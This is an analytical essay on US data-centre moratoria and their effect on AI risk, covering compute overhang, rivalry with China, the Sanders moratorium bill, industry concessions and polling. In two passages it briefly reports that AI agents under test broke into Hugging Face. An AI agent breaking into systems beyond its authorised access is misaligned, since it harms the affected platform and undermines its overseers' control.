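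A pause can also make later progress faster by creating a **compute overhang**, unused room for progress that builds up during the pause and that companies can exploit as soon as it ends. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) cites the World Wide Web as a precedent, which spread suddenly because the ingredients were already there. After a pause in AI, the ingredients would be better algorithms, unspent money, prepared sites and perhaps stockpiled chips. Models might then improve in large steps, leaving people less time to notice a dangerous ability before the next one appeared.

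The danger of a sudden jump is greatest when governments stop training but allow construction. After a one-year ban on large training runs, companies would have 2.5 times as much compute as they had at the start. A halt to construction holds back the supply of computers. Companies could store chips in the meantime, but chips lose value as better ones come out, and a new data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build. Rystad Energy expects the Texas shortfall to take about a year to disappear, so the recovery there would be fast but not sudden.

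Algorithms would still improve during a construction halt, so some overhang is unavoidable. If companies had caught up by the time AI became dangerous, the halt would have gained no time, and people would have had to cope with faster change in the meantime.

**Rivals.** Many opponents of moratoria fear that a pause would let China take the lead. Lacalle argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it has, and cites a Chinese ministry's figure that China's AI computing capacity rose 146% in a year. That is almost a 2.5-fold increase, the same rate at which the world's additions are growing. China would therefore stay about as far behind the United States, proportionally, if American growth continued as before. If American growth stopped completely, China would need a little over two years at that rate to catch up, since it has about a seventh as much compute.

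A delay of days or weeks would hardly change this. Lacalle also expects China's data centres to grow from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 60 GW by 2030, an increase that Rystad Energy expects the United States to match in about one year. China is short of chips rather than buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) supports keeping democracies ahead but argues that this requires only a shift in relative progress, not faster building overall. Tighter export controls could produce such a shift even if American construction slowed.

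However, a lead in compute may matter less than it seems. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall 60-fold a year, much faster than the usual estimate of threefold. A rival with a seventh of the leader's compute would match the leader's current models in a little under two years at the threefold rate, but in less than six months at the 60-fold rate. The higher figure is uncertain, partly because the data leave out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown. If it is even roughly right, a one-year American pause could erase most of the US lead in capability well before China had as many chips as the US.

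Local bans create a similar problem among American companies. A refused permit delays the company that wanted the site, while its competitors carry on. If campaigners mostly delayed a careful developer, a less careful one could reach dangerous capabilities first. There is no evidence that campaigners have done this, but residents choose their targets by location, not by a company's safety record.

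**Safety work.** Safety researchers also need compute to test large models and study how they work inside. They may be the first to lose it in a shortage, because their work brings in no revenue. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is happening. According to Globaia's summary of a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by the research group METR, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

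But safety research probably depends less on compute than training does. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that researchers' labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to OpenAI's algorithmic research and experimental compute for one-third. If safety research is similar, 10% less compute would reduce its total input by only about 3%. Developers could keep up their safety work through a modest shortage without giving up much, though no moratorium so far requires them to.

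Large data centres are easy to find, which could help governments enforce limits on AI. Masley considers it lucky that frontier models need a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat. He worries that opposition could spread the computers across smaller buildings, making it harder for outsiders to see who was training what. Ohio's proposed limit of 25 MW would encourage this, since a company would need 40 buildings of that size to reach a gigawatt.

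The concern that campaigns will push developers towards smaller data centres is reasonable for laws that limit the size of a building, but not for the ordinary refusals that make up most of the campaigns' victories. So far, developers who avoid hostile towns seem to be planning gigawatt campuses in the countryside.

### Local bans, a national halt and an international agreement

Local bans delay AI so little that most of these objections hardly apply to them. The delay is too short to be useful to China or to safety researchers, and it builds up almost no overhang. The bans' direct effect on capability-driven risk is probably close to zero, and whether they raise or lower it depends on which company loses a site and where that company goes next.

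A national halt would have much larger effects, good and bad. Suppose that the United States added no AI compute for a year, while every other country's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and none of them received chips meant for America. The world would end the year with 43% less compute than expected, putting it about seven months behind schedule. A second year would add only five months to the delay, because other countries would by then account for most of the growth. American companies would be two years behind unless they could rent capacity abroad.

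The delay would be shorter and start later if the law let developers finish the 58 GW already under construction. It would also be shorter if chipmakers sold the chips to other countries. To prevent such sales, the federal moratorium bill would restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI rules. Asterisk objects that many of these conditions have nothing to do with AI safety and that they would impose American domestic priorities on other countries. A bill with fewer conditions, all about dangerous models, would be easier to defend abroad and would still block the main way around the halt. Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, though he isn't sure.

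An international agreement to stop building data centres would largely solve the problem of rivals, because no participating country could overtake another by continuing to build. A year's halt would then delay growth in computing power by a full year. Developers would still improve algorithms using existing chips, and companies everywhere would rush to build when the agreement ended. Governments could reduce that rush by letting capacity grow again in limited steps.

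Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating, and the size of AI data centres makes this easier. A country would have trouble hiding a gigawatt campus during construction. Epoch AI tracks large sites with satellite images and permits, and its estimate for Horinger shows that outsiders can judge a site's capacity even in China. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so any agreement that limited training as well as construction would also need inspectors inside the buildings.

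## A building halt as leverage for AI law

Local bans hardly slow AI, but campaigners could still use them to reduce its risks by offering to drop the bans in return for rules on AI itself, such as compulsory safety tests. AI companies need land, permits and power, so a movement that can withhold these has something to bargain with. The halt would have to last only until somebody agreed to the rules. Astra Taylor, an organiser who defended the campaigns in The Guardian with Saul Levin, makes this case in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Taylor argues that ordinary people need leverage because they have no direct line to the president and can't match the companies' donations, and that a data centre gives them a place near home to apply it.

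### When a halt can buy a law

Companies will bargain only if they find the threat of a building halt credible, and only with someone who can withdraw it. A town council can lift its own moratorium but not another town's, and it can't regulate AI models nationally. Congress could both end a national halt and pass an AI law. The negotiator must also make demands about AI itself, because a company that faces only complaints about noise will build a quieter cooling plant and leave its AI work unchanged.

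Finally, the halt must threaten companies with a greater loss than the rules would. A company that cares only about money should concede if

*(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L > C*

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of a halt if the company refuses, p<sub>1</sub> is the chance if it concedes, L is what the halt would cost it, and C is the cost of the rules. The Carnegie Endowment puts the cost of opening a 100 MW centre a year late at about $550 million. At that rate, a national halt that delayed a year's worth of American construction by twelve months would cost the industry roughly $165 billion. The true figure would be lower, because owners of existing data centres could raise their prices. At $165 billion, a concession that cut the chance of such a halt by two percentage points would be worth about $3.3 billion.

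The same calculation can make the bargain fail. Companies will look for the cheapest concession that ends the threat of a building halt, and paying for electricity may be enough to do that without an AI law.

### The federal moratorium bill

The most ambitious attempt at such a trade is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. The definition also includes any site of more than 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cools individual components with piped liquid.

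From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed". Developers would have to stop work on buildings they had already started, including most of the 58 GW now under construction. The ban on upgrades would probably also prevent owners from replacing old chips with new ones, since the definition of a data centre includes its server racks. The bill would come close to a complete American halt, which after one year would leave the world's AI compute about seven months behind where it would otherwise be.

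The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws to ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
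- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Today companies can keep building if Congress passes no AI law, but under the moratorium they could not build until it did. This would give them a strong reason to lobby for legislation that many of them now resist. They would also lobby for a simple repeal, since a later Congress could end the halt without meeting any of the conditions. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could block a repeal that lacked safety rules.

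The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start at once, before the United States had passed such laws itself.

Neither chamber has voted on the bill. By the end of August, Sanders had no co-sponsors in the Senate (LegiScan, *US SB4214*, 2026). The House version, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, now has 20 Democratic co-sponsors, according to a hostile column, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026). In July, the House energy committee was not considering a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, wants a national moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI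 Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). He would normally become the committee's chair now that Democrats have won the House.

On 17 November several House Democrats and two newly elected members gathered outside the Capitol to call for the bill's passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold more than 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster. They will also be far from the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto by President Trump.

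### The arguments over the bill

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk that the bill's definition is too broad. AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025, and some data centres for ordinary business computing also exceed the thresholds for size and rack power. But a typical non-AI rack draws about 10 kilowatts, half the threshold, so many ordinary data centres would not be covered. A narrower definition would also be easier to evade, because an owner can switch the same chips between AI and other work. The clause about models "at scale" is harder to defend because it gives no number, so a university with a small cluster could not be sure whether it was covered.

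Purser also objects to the long list of conditions, because tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. A reader replied that the list builds a coalition, because people who worry about jobs or the environment are more willing to hear about AI risk from someone who takes their concerns seriously. That is a good reason to include the list in a bill meant to spread an idea, but it weakens the bill as an offer in a negotiation. Each extra demand makes it harder to concede, and a company willing to accept safety reviews might still fight a duty to prevent job losses.

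The bill's safety terms are vague. It names no tests, no agency and no capability level above which a model would need closer review. The phrase "safe and effective" comes from drug law, where a regulator worked out the details over decades, and Congress could give an AI regulator the same job. But a Congress eager to end the halt could also create a weak review and declare the condition met. The language has already shifted. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed threats to "the future of humanity", while *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, listed threats to "long-term economic and social stability".

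A review before release would also come too late for some accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A law that governed only finished products would not have covered those tests.

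The bill does not direct the president to negotiate a treaty, although its opening findings report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are open to a slowdown if other countries join in. The sponsors rely instead on the export ban, which they say would stop a global race. The ban would give other governments a reason to pass AI laws, since those that did could buy American chips. But the United States would be demanding laws that it did not yet have itself, and other countries would have to match all the bill's conditions, even the one on union jobs. Purser would reserve America's power over chips for an agreement on safety.

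Purser's main objection is that the bill regulates buildings instead of models. Asterisk calls the plan a double bank shot, "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities". Purser would rather have Congress fund an AI safety institute that could test frontier models and make the tests compulsory. The bill's reporting rules support this objection. Each quarter, the Secretary of Energy would have to publish eleven kinds of information about every AI data centre, including its noise, cooling chemicals and wages. None of this information concerns the chips or the models that run on them.

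The sponsors can reply that the first condition for lifting the halt is a law on AI products. The energy secretary could also inspect sites and issue subpoenas, powers that a later AI law could extend to training runs. In September Sanders introduced a second bill that governs models directly. As Heffernan describes it, nobody could train or modify an AI system above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, about a tenth of what a recent frontier model takes, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The case that this bill would reduce capability-driven risk is much stronger, although it has not had a hearing either.

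Critics on the left doubt that a halt would weaken the companies at all. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, the environmental scholar Holly Buck calls a moratorium a "strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further. For example, firms that already own data centres could charge more for them, while new competitors could not build their own. Buck wants governments to regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor and Levin wrote their Guardian article in reply. Taylor likes the idea of democratic control, but says nobody will get it from the companies without leverage, and credits the campaigns with changing the political conversation.

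The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think AI companies may prefer a fight over data centres to one over rules for using AI to replace human work in fields such as software, law and medicine. They argue that the companies can live with losing many proposed data centres and can overcome protests when a site really matters to them, but expect to make far more money from those uses of AI. If so, threatening to block data centres is a weak way to win the rules, because the companies would be giving up something they value more than the buildings they would get in return. Schneier and Sanders want campaigners to move on to state regulation and a tax on AI computing. Unlike AI safety groups, they regard talk of catastrophic AI as largely marketing, and they want campaigns to concentrate on corporate power.

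Brookings worries that moratoria may calm communities for a while without slowing the national building boom. The federal bill's quarterly reports would at least provide much of the public information that Brookings wants from a pause. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, supports a time-limited national moratorium so that states, towns and utility regulators can write their own protections. It also wants a clause to stop federal law from overriding stricter local rules. A fixed end date makes a halt easier to pass but weakens it as leverage, because companies can wait.

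David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, expects the campaigns to work without any deal, as a "bankshot". He thinks local fights will slow the stream of new products and bold predictions that keeps investors excited. The financial bubble around AI would then burst, AI executives would lose political power, and the public would gain more say over the technology.

The first steps Karpf describes have not happened yet, because construction has grown despite the campaigns. *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, a UA.News article relaying a Guardian story, reports that investors sold AI shares heavily after the November elections, partly because they feared pauses in construction. Doubts about revenue may have mattered more. A real crash would probably slow AI more than any ban so far, because companies are borrowing to build, but it would not put a safety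 law in place.

### What the pressure has bought

Companies have mostly offered money. In early 2026 Microsoft voluntarily pledged to pay more for its data centres' electricity, the biggest example Heatmap News found of companies trying to pre-empt complaints about energy. *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that technology executives made a voluntary promise at the White House in March to pay for the power they use.

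The government's first measures were also weak. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The act would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for new infrastructure, but would let them refuse (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs*, 2026).

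The largest concession so far is in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported on 1 December that Congress had approved it. Trump had said he would sign it. The act's cost rules apply to data centres above 20 MW (TechRadar, *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, 2026). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the act, estimates that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over the next decade, $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The extra cost is about $3.5 billion a year, less than half a percent of what the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026.

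The companies get a lot in return. The act sets a two-year target for major federal environmental reviews, which now take more than four years on average, and a 150-day deadline for challenging many permits in court (EC&M's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Accelerate Energy Infrastructure Development*). If the act let just 3 GW of data centres a year open three months earlier, owners would gain about $5 billion a year, based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what delay costs, which is more than they would pay in extra charges.

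The act might therefore increase AI risk slightly, because it should speed up the supply of electricity, the main limit on new American data centres. The campaigns are not solely responsible for this, because Congress also wanted faster permits for other reasons. Campaigners did not agree to the trade either. The Sierra Club and other large environmental groups opposed the act, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026), and Hawley, who wants a moratorium, voted against it. Senators negotiated among themselves over how to respond to public anger about electricity bills, and none of them was bargaining for AI safety.

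None of these concessions concerns the safety of AI models, partly because politicians who threaten a halt rarely ask for safety measures. In August Senator Raphael Warnock visited the site of a planned OpenAI data centre in Georgia and called for a statewide moratorium. OpenAI is one of the companies that safety campaigners would most want to bargain with. But according to Newsweek, Warnock would exempt any project that did not raise bills, pollute, make noise or rely on secret or overly generous deals. OpenAI could meet all of these conditions and still train any model it wanted at the site.

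The plans for 2027 also cover data centres but not AI models. The day after the midterms, the technology policy group Chamber of Progress urged Democrats to pass laws on data centres' electricity, water use and local benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Representative Greg Landsman is preparing a "mega" bill on power, water, secrecy and farmland (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

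Some Democrats want to regulate AI developers directly. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to test leading models and would clarify companies' legal liability. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants a federal agency to oversee AI developers. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports both plans, and also that the priority of Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, is electricity costs.

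The campaigns may have helped make such bills possible by helping Democrats win. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the strongest supporters of data centres in Congress were the most likely to lose their seats. This is weak evidence, because Republicans did badly overall and were more likely to support data centres. Voters also had other reasons to want AI laws in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

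### Election money and attempts at pre-emption

The industry has also spent heavily on politics. Taylor cites an estimate by Bernie Sanders that the AI sector put $400 million into the 2026 elections. This is a large sum in politics but only about 0.05% of the largest technology companies' planned spending for the year. Much of the money went towards influencing AI regulation, not data centre policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other wealthy executives backed a committee that campaigned against supporters of strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the spending proved the campaigns against data centres had momentum, but it may show only that companies feared AI laws.

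Companies and their allies in government have also tried to get around local refusals. Developers sued Saline, Michigan, a town of 3,000 people, and won a settlement that let the OpenAI project go ahead (Schneier and Sanders). The Trump administration wants data centres on public land, partly to bypass state and local opposition, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Developers already have plans for Army land in Texas and Utah and a federal nuclear site in Kentucky (TechRadar's *New US bill seeks to block data centers from federal forests*).

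Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, would end the local threat. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an AT&T executive called in November for federal permitting rules that replace conflicting state ones. States could also override their towns, as some have done to get more housing built, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers this unlikely for data centres because they are so unpopular. By contrast, Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, has proposed protecting towns that refuse a data centre from developers' lawsuits (Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026)), and Democrats have several bills to keep data centres off public land.

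Federal pre-emption of state laws on AI models matters more for AI risk than pre-emption of zoning. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 combined light federal rules for AI with a ban on states passing their own. If Congress adopted it, a state could still refuse to allow a data centre, but it could no longer offer permission in exchange for a state AI safety law.

### "Plan B is Bernie"

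Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, the group that Anthropic funds. In March he warned that the White House was taking a risk by pursuing such limited rules, because if it failed to get them, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". In other words, an industry that holds out for almost no regulation may end up with a construction ban. Carson has an interest in saying so, because his group wants moderate rules and benefits if companies fear something worse.

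The threat was weak at the time, and the article that quoted Carson called Sanders's bill all but certain to fail. It is stronger now. Hawley, a Republican, has called for a moratorium, and Meta's president has said that the elections will make data centres harder to build. Even so, a national halt before Trump leaves office in January 2029 would need either his signature or the many Republican votes required to override his veto. Congress has also found a much cheaper alternative to Sanders's bill, which is to raise grid charges. As long as voters accept that alternative, companies have little reason to make concessions on AI models.

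Carson's warning is more convincing in the states, where governors have already paused permits and legislatures can pass AI laws unless Congress stops them. Texas has 27% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, according to a Wells Fargo estimate that Heffernan cites. Its next governor, Gina Hinojosa, wants protections in place before the planned halt ends. She has not asked for independent tests of frontier models, but if she made them a condition, developers would have to weigh the tests against access to the country's largest construction market.

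## Public opinion and the coalition against data centres

Politicians who threaten to halt data centre construction rarely ask for rules on AI models in return, although most voters say they would like both. But between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to data centres grew fast while demand for AI regulation hardly changed. The campaigns' ability to influence AI itself depends partly on how closely opposition to data centres is linked to support for AI regulation.

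### What the polls found

In March, 71% of the 1,000 adults Gallup (2026) polled by telephone opposed a data centre in their area "to support artificial intelligence", including 48% who strongly opposed it. Opposition has grown since. Heatmap Pro has asked registered voters the same question four times, and the share opposed rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

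Other pollsters also found majorities against local data centres. The table includes figures from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and an NBC News exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Opposed |
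|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | AI data centre in your area | 71% |
| Change Research | 3–7 April | 2,702 registered voters | Data centres in your local area | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centres in your area, with a neutral option | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | New data centre near where you live | 75% |
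| NBC News | November | Midterm voters | New data centre in your community | 76% |

The wording of a poll greatly affects how much opposition it finds. In February and March, Gallup found 71% opposed but Annenberg found only 49%, probably in large part because its survey offered a neutral answer. A quarter of people chose that answer in the summer. Only polls that repeat the same question can reliably show a trend.

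In January Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults about the effects of data centres, which it described as buildings that power streaming, AI, online banking and other things. A quarter had heard nothing about them. Nearly 40% thought they were mostly bad for the environment and home energy costs, according to TechSpot, but the most common view was that they helped local jobs and tax revenue.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a local data centre, and voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI. The polls do not show which opinion came first. People who dislike AI may turn against data centres, people angry about a local data centre may turn against AI, or a general distrust of technology companies may produce both.

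In the NBC poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet in a survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% said AI had driven their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are compatible, because a voter can consider data centres important and still care more about prices. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug makers, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

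### Do people oppose the buildings or AI?

Masley thinks opponents of data centres mostly mean what they say. In April, Gallup asked them to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy (Gallup, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, depending on how much Gallup's two categories of AI concerns overlap. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28% raised the environment and 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

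Masley also points to the timing. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since around ChatGPT's release, while support for data centres collapsed within a year. Similarly, the Annenberg surveys found that local opposition rose by 12 points over four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country showed no statistically significant change (42% in the spring and 39% in the summer). Masley blames years of alarming news coverage of water and electricity. Anger at the technology companies seems a weaker explanation, since only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country.

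Others see data centres as a stand-in for worries about AI, jobs and inequality, as Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) puts it. They argue that the opposition is out of proportion to the harm. In Gallup's March survey, only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Data centres have also polled worse than coal plants, which harm their neighbours' health much more. Facts about the buildings seem to change few minds. Cygnal's founder told focus groups that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, and some participants replied that those already worked fine.

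Only 8% of opponents have also lived near a data centre, according to Fortune (2026), and Pew found in April that living near an existing or planned one made little difference to people's views (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026)). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can fear a higher bill before it arrives, and someone who has lived for years beside a small urban data centre may not know what a gigawatt campus is like.

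Experiments provide better evidence than people's stated reasons, but their results conflict. Researchers at the University of Virginia randomly varied whether people considered a data centre, a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged data centres by what they thought of the AI industry. But in November 2025, a YouGov survey for Harvard's Salata Institute found that Americans judged data centres much like other big industrial projects. Both could be right if people came to associate data centres with the AI industry as the issue became national news.

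Change Research tested whether mentioning AI affects opposition to data centres. Half of its sample read that data centres power technologies such as AI, and the other half only that they store and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, and the results for building them locally barely differed. With about 1,350 people in each half, the four-point gap is only just larger than the margin of error. The test may also understate the effect of AI, because many people already associate data centres with it.

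Local conditions seem to matter more, at least in polls. Climate Power (2026), an environmental campaign group, found that Americans supported data centres that ran on clean energy but opposed those that ran on natural gas or coal. In a Morning Consult poll published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), 58% of voters would let a project go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for its infrastructure and went through a public review, and 24% would still stop it. Both groups had an interest in these answers. Both questions also asked people to assume that the developer would keep its promises, which a town council may doubt.

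A survey could separate the two motives by varying them independently. Each person would read about one proposed building, always of the same size. The researchers would randomly decide whether it trained AI models or stored hospital records, and whether it raised local bills or came with a binding guarantee that it would not. They could then estimate

*opposition = a + b × AI + c × cost + d × (AI × cost)*

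where AI and cost are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the buildings merely stand in for AI, *b* should be large, because people would oppose an AI building even when it cost them nothing. If Masley is right, *c* should be much larger. A large *d* would mean that people mind the same bill more when AI is the cause. The researchers would need about 5,000 people to detect an effect of four points reliably, and more to measure *d*. They would also have to ask whether people believed the guarantee.

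Until somebody runs such a survey, a mixture of the two motives seems most likely. Unease about AI was already common and did not grow, so it can't by itself explain the sudden rise in opposition. But it may explain why people so readily believed the worst claims about data centres. Masley similarly suggests that people feel too ambivalent about AI to bother checking them.

The rise in opposition has not yet increased demand for controls on AI. In both Annenberg surveys, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, although local opposition to data centres rose by 12 points between the two. Support for regulation was therefore broad before most of the campaigns began. But it lacks intensity, and the campaigns could add some if the people who now pack council meetings about data centres also began to turn up in support of AI laws.

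### The coalition and its strains

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have little influence over the movement. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, calls traditional AI safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in the same article that environmental and labour groups will prevail whenever aims within the coalition conflict, because they have bigger lobbies and more supporters. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the federal moratorium bill, Sanders talked at length about the risk of extinction. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" too, but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

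The groups can cooperate as long as they all want to stop the same data centre, but a developer's offer can divide them. Clean power might satisfy an environmental group, and union jobs might satisfy a labour group, but neither would make the AI models run there safer. The threat of job losses from AI gives labour and safety groups more in common. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan feared AI would eliminate the careers they were training for.

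Conservatives have their own organisation, Humans First, which began as an AI safety project. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, set up the legal entity in January 2026, and that the centre lent it money. Humans First was meant to have a left wing and a right wing, but by April it had become a purely conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The left wing is becoming a separate organisation, and the writer Joe Allen, who had helped found Humans First, left over the split.

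Humans First then turned to data centres, and in the summer it joined residents of Kenilworth, New Jersey, in protesting against one planned by the company CoreWeave. Some progressives had worried about marching with a group linked to Trump's supporters, but most of the 30 or so protesters knew little about the group beyond its name. The protest was peaceful. Violence by even a few opponents of data centres would endanger people and could break up such a mixed coalition.

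Critics on the right have attacked the group over its origins. They call it a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, because a foundation rooted in that movement gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million. (The same foundation is Transformer's main funder.) On the left, Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused safety advocates of "coziness around AI development".

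Primary elections in North Carolina and California worsened the strain by putting safety advocates at odds with progressives who gave catastrophic risks little weight. A reader who replied to Hashim said that progressives would be sceptical of Anthropic "forever" after it helped defeat Nida Allam, a progressive candidate in North Carolina, and that some had lost enthusiasm for Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, once Anthropic began to fund him. This is one person's impression, but safety groups do face a dilemma, because the candidate most likely to pass a law on AI models may not be the one most hostile to data centres. A group that backs the first can lose allies it needs for the next vote.

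### Would a moratorium crowd out AI regulation?

Masley worries that voters who got a moratorium would see less need for a law on AI models. Moratoria are popular. In a Heatmap Pro poll of 4,118 registered voters in May, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national halt.

Voters have shown little sign of being satisfied so far. Demand for AI regulation held steady in the Annenberg survey, and Cygnal's respondents still wanted a crackdown after the November votes. But the Annenberg survey ended five days after New York's moratorium began, too early to show how people feel once their own state has acted. A better test would track whether support for rules on AI models falls in New York relative to similar states without a moratorium.

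Politicians are a bigger concern than voters, because they could respond to public anger with rules on grid costs but not on AI models. ARI's poll suggests that many people would accept this. Supporters of a coalition reply that safety groups can prevent it only by being involved when politicians draft the rules. Masley accepts that the public could get both a moratorium and serious regulation, and that the backlash is a chance to invite many more people to think about AI.

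### Is the issue becoming partisan?

Democrats oppose data centres more strongly than Republicans do. In Heatmap Pro's August poll, opposition exceeded support by 75 points among Democrats and 43 points among Republicans (Common Dreams). Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that support had fallen most among Democrats since January. The election may widen the gap, because Trump defended data centres and Democrats benefited from opposing them. An exit poll for Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

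This would matter for AI safety because any federal law will need Republican votes while Trump is president. Yet data centres divide the parties less than AI regulation does. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to oppose local data centres (69% to 54%) and 22 points more likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% to 58%). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also sees little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in local votes to restrict data centres.

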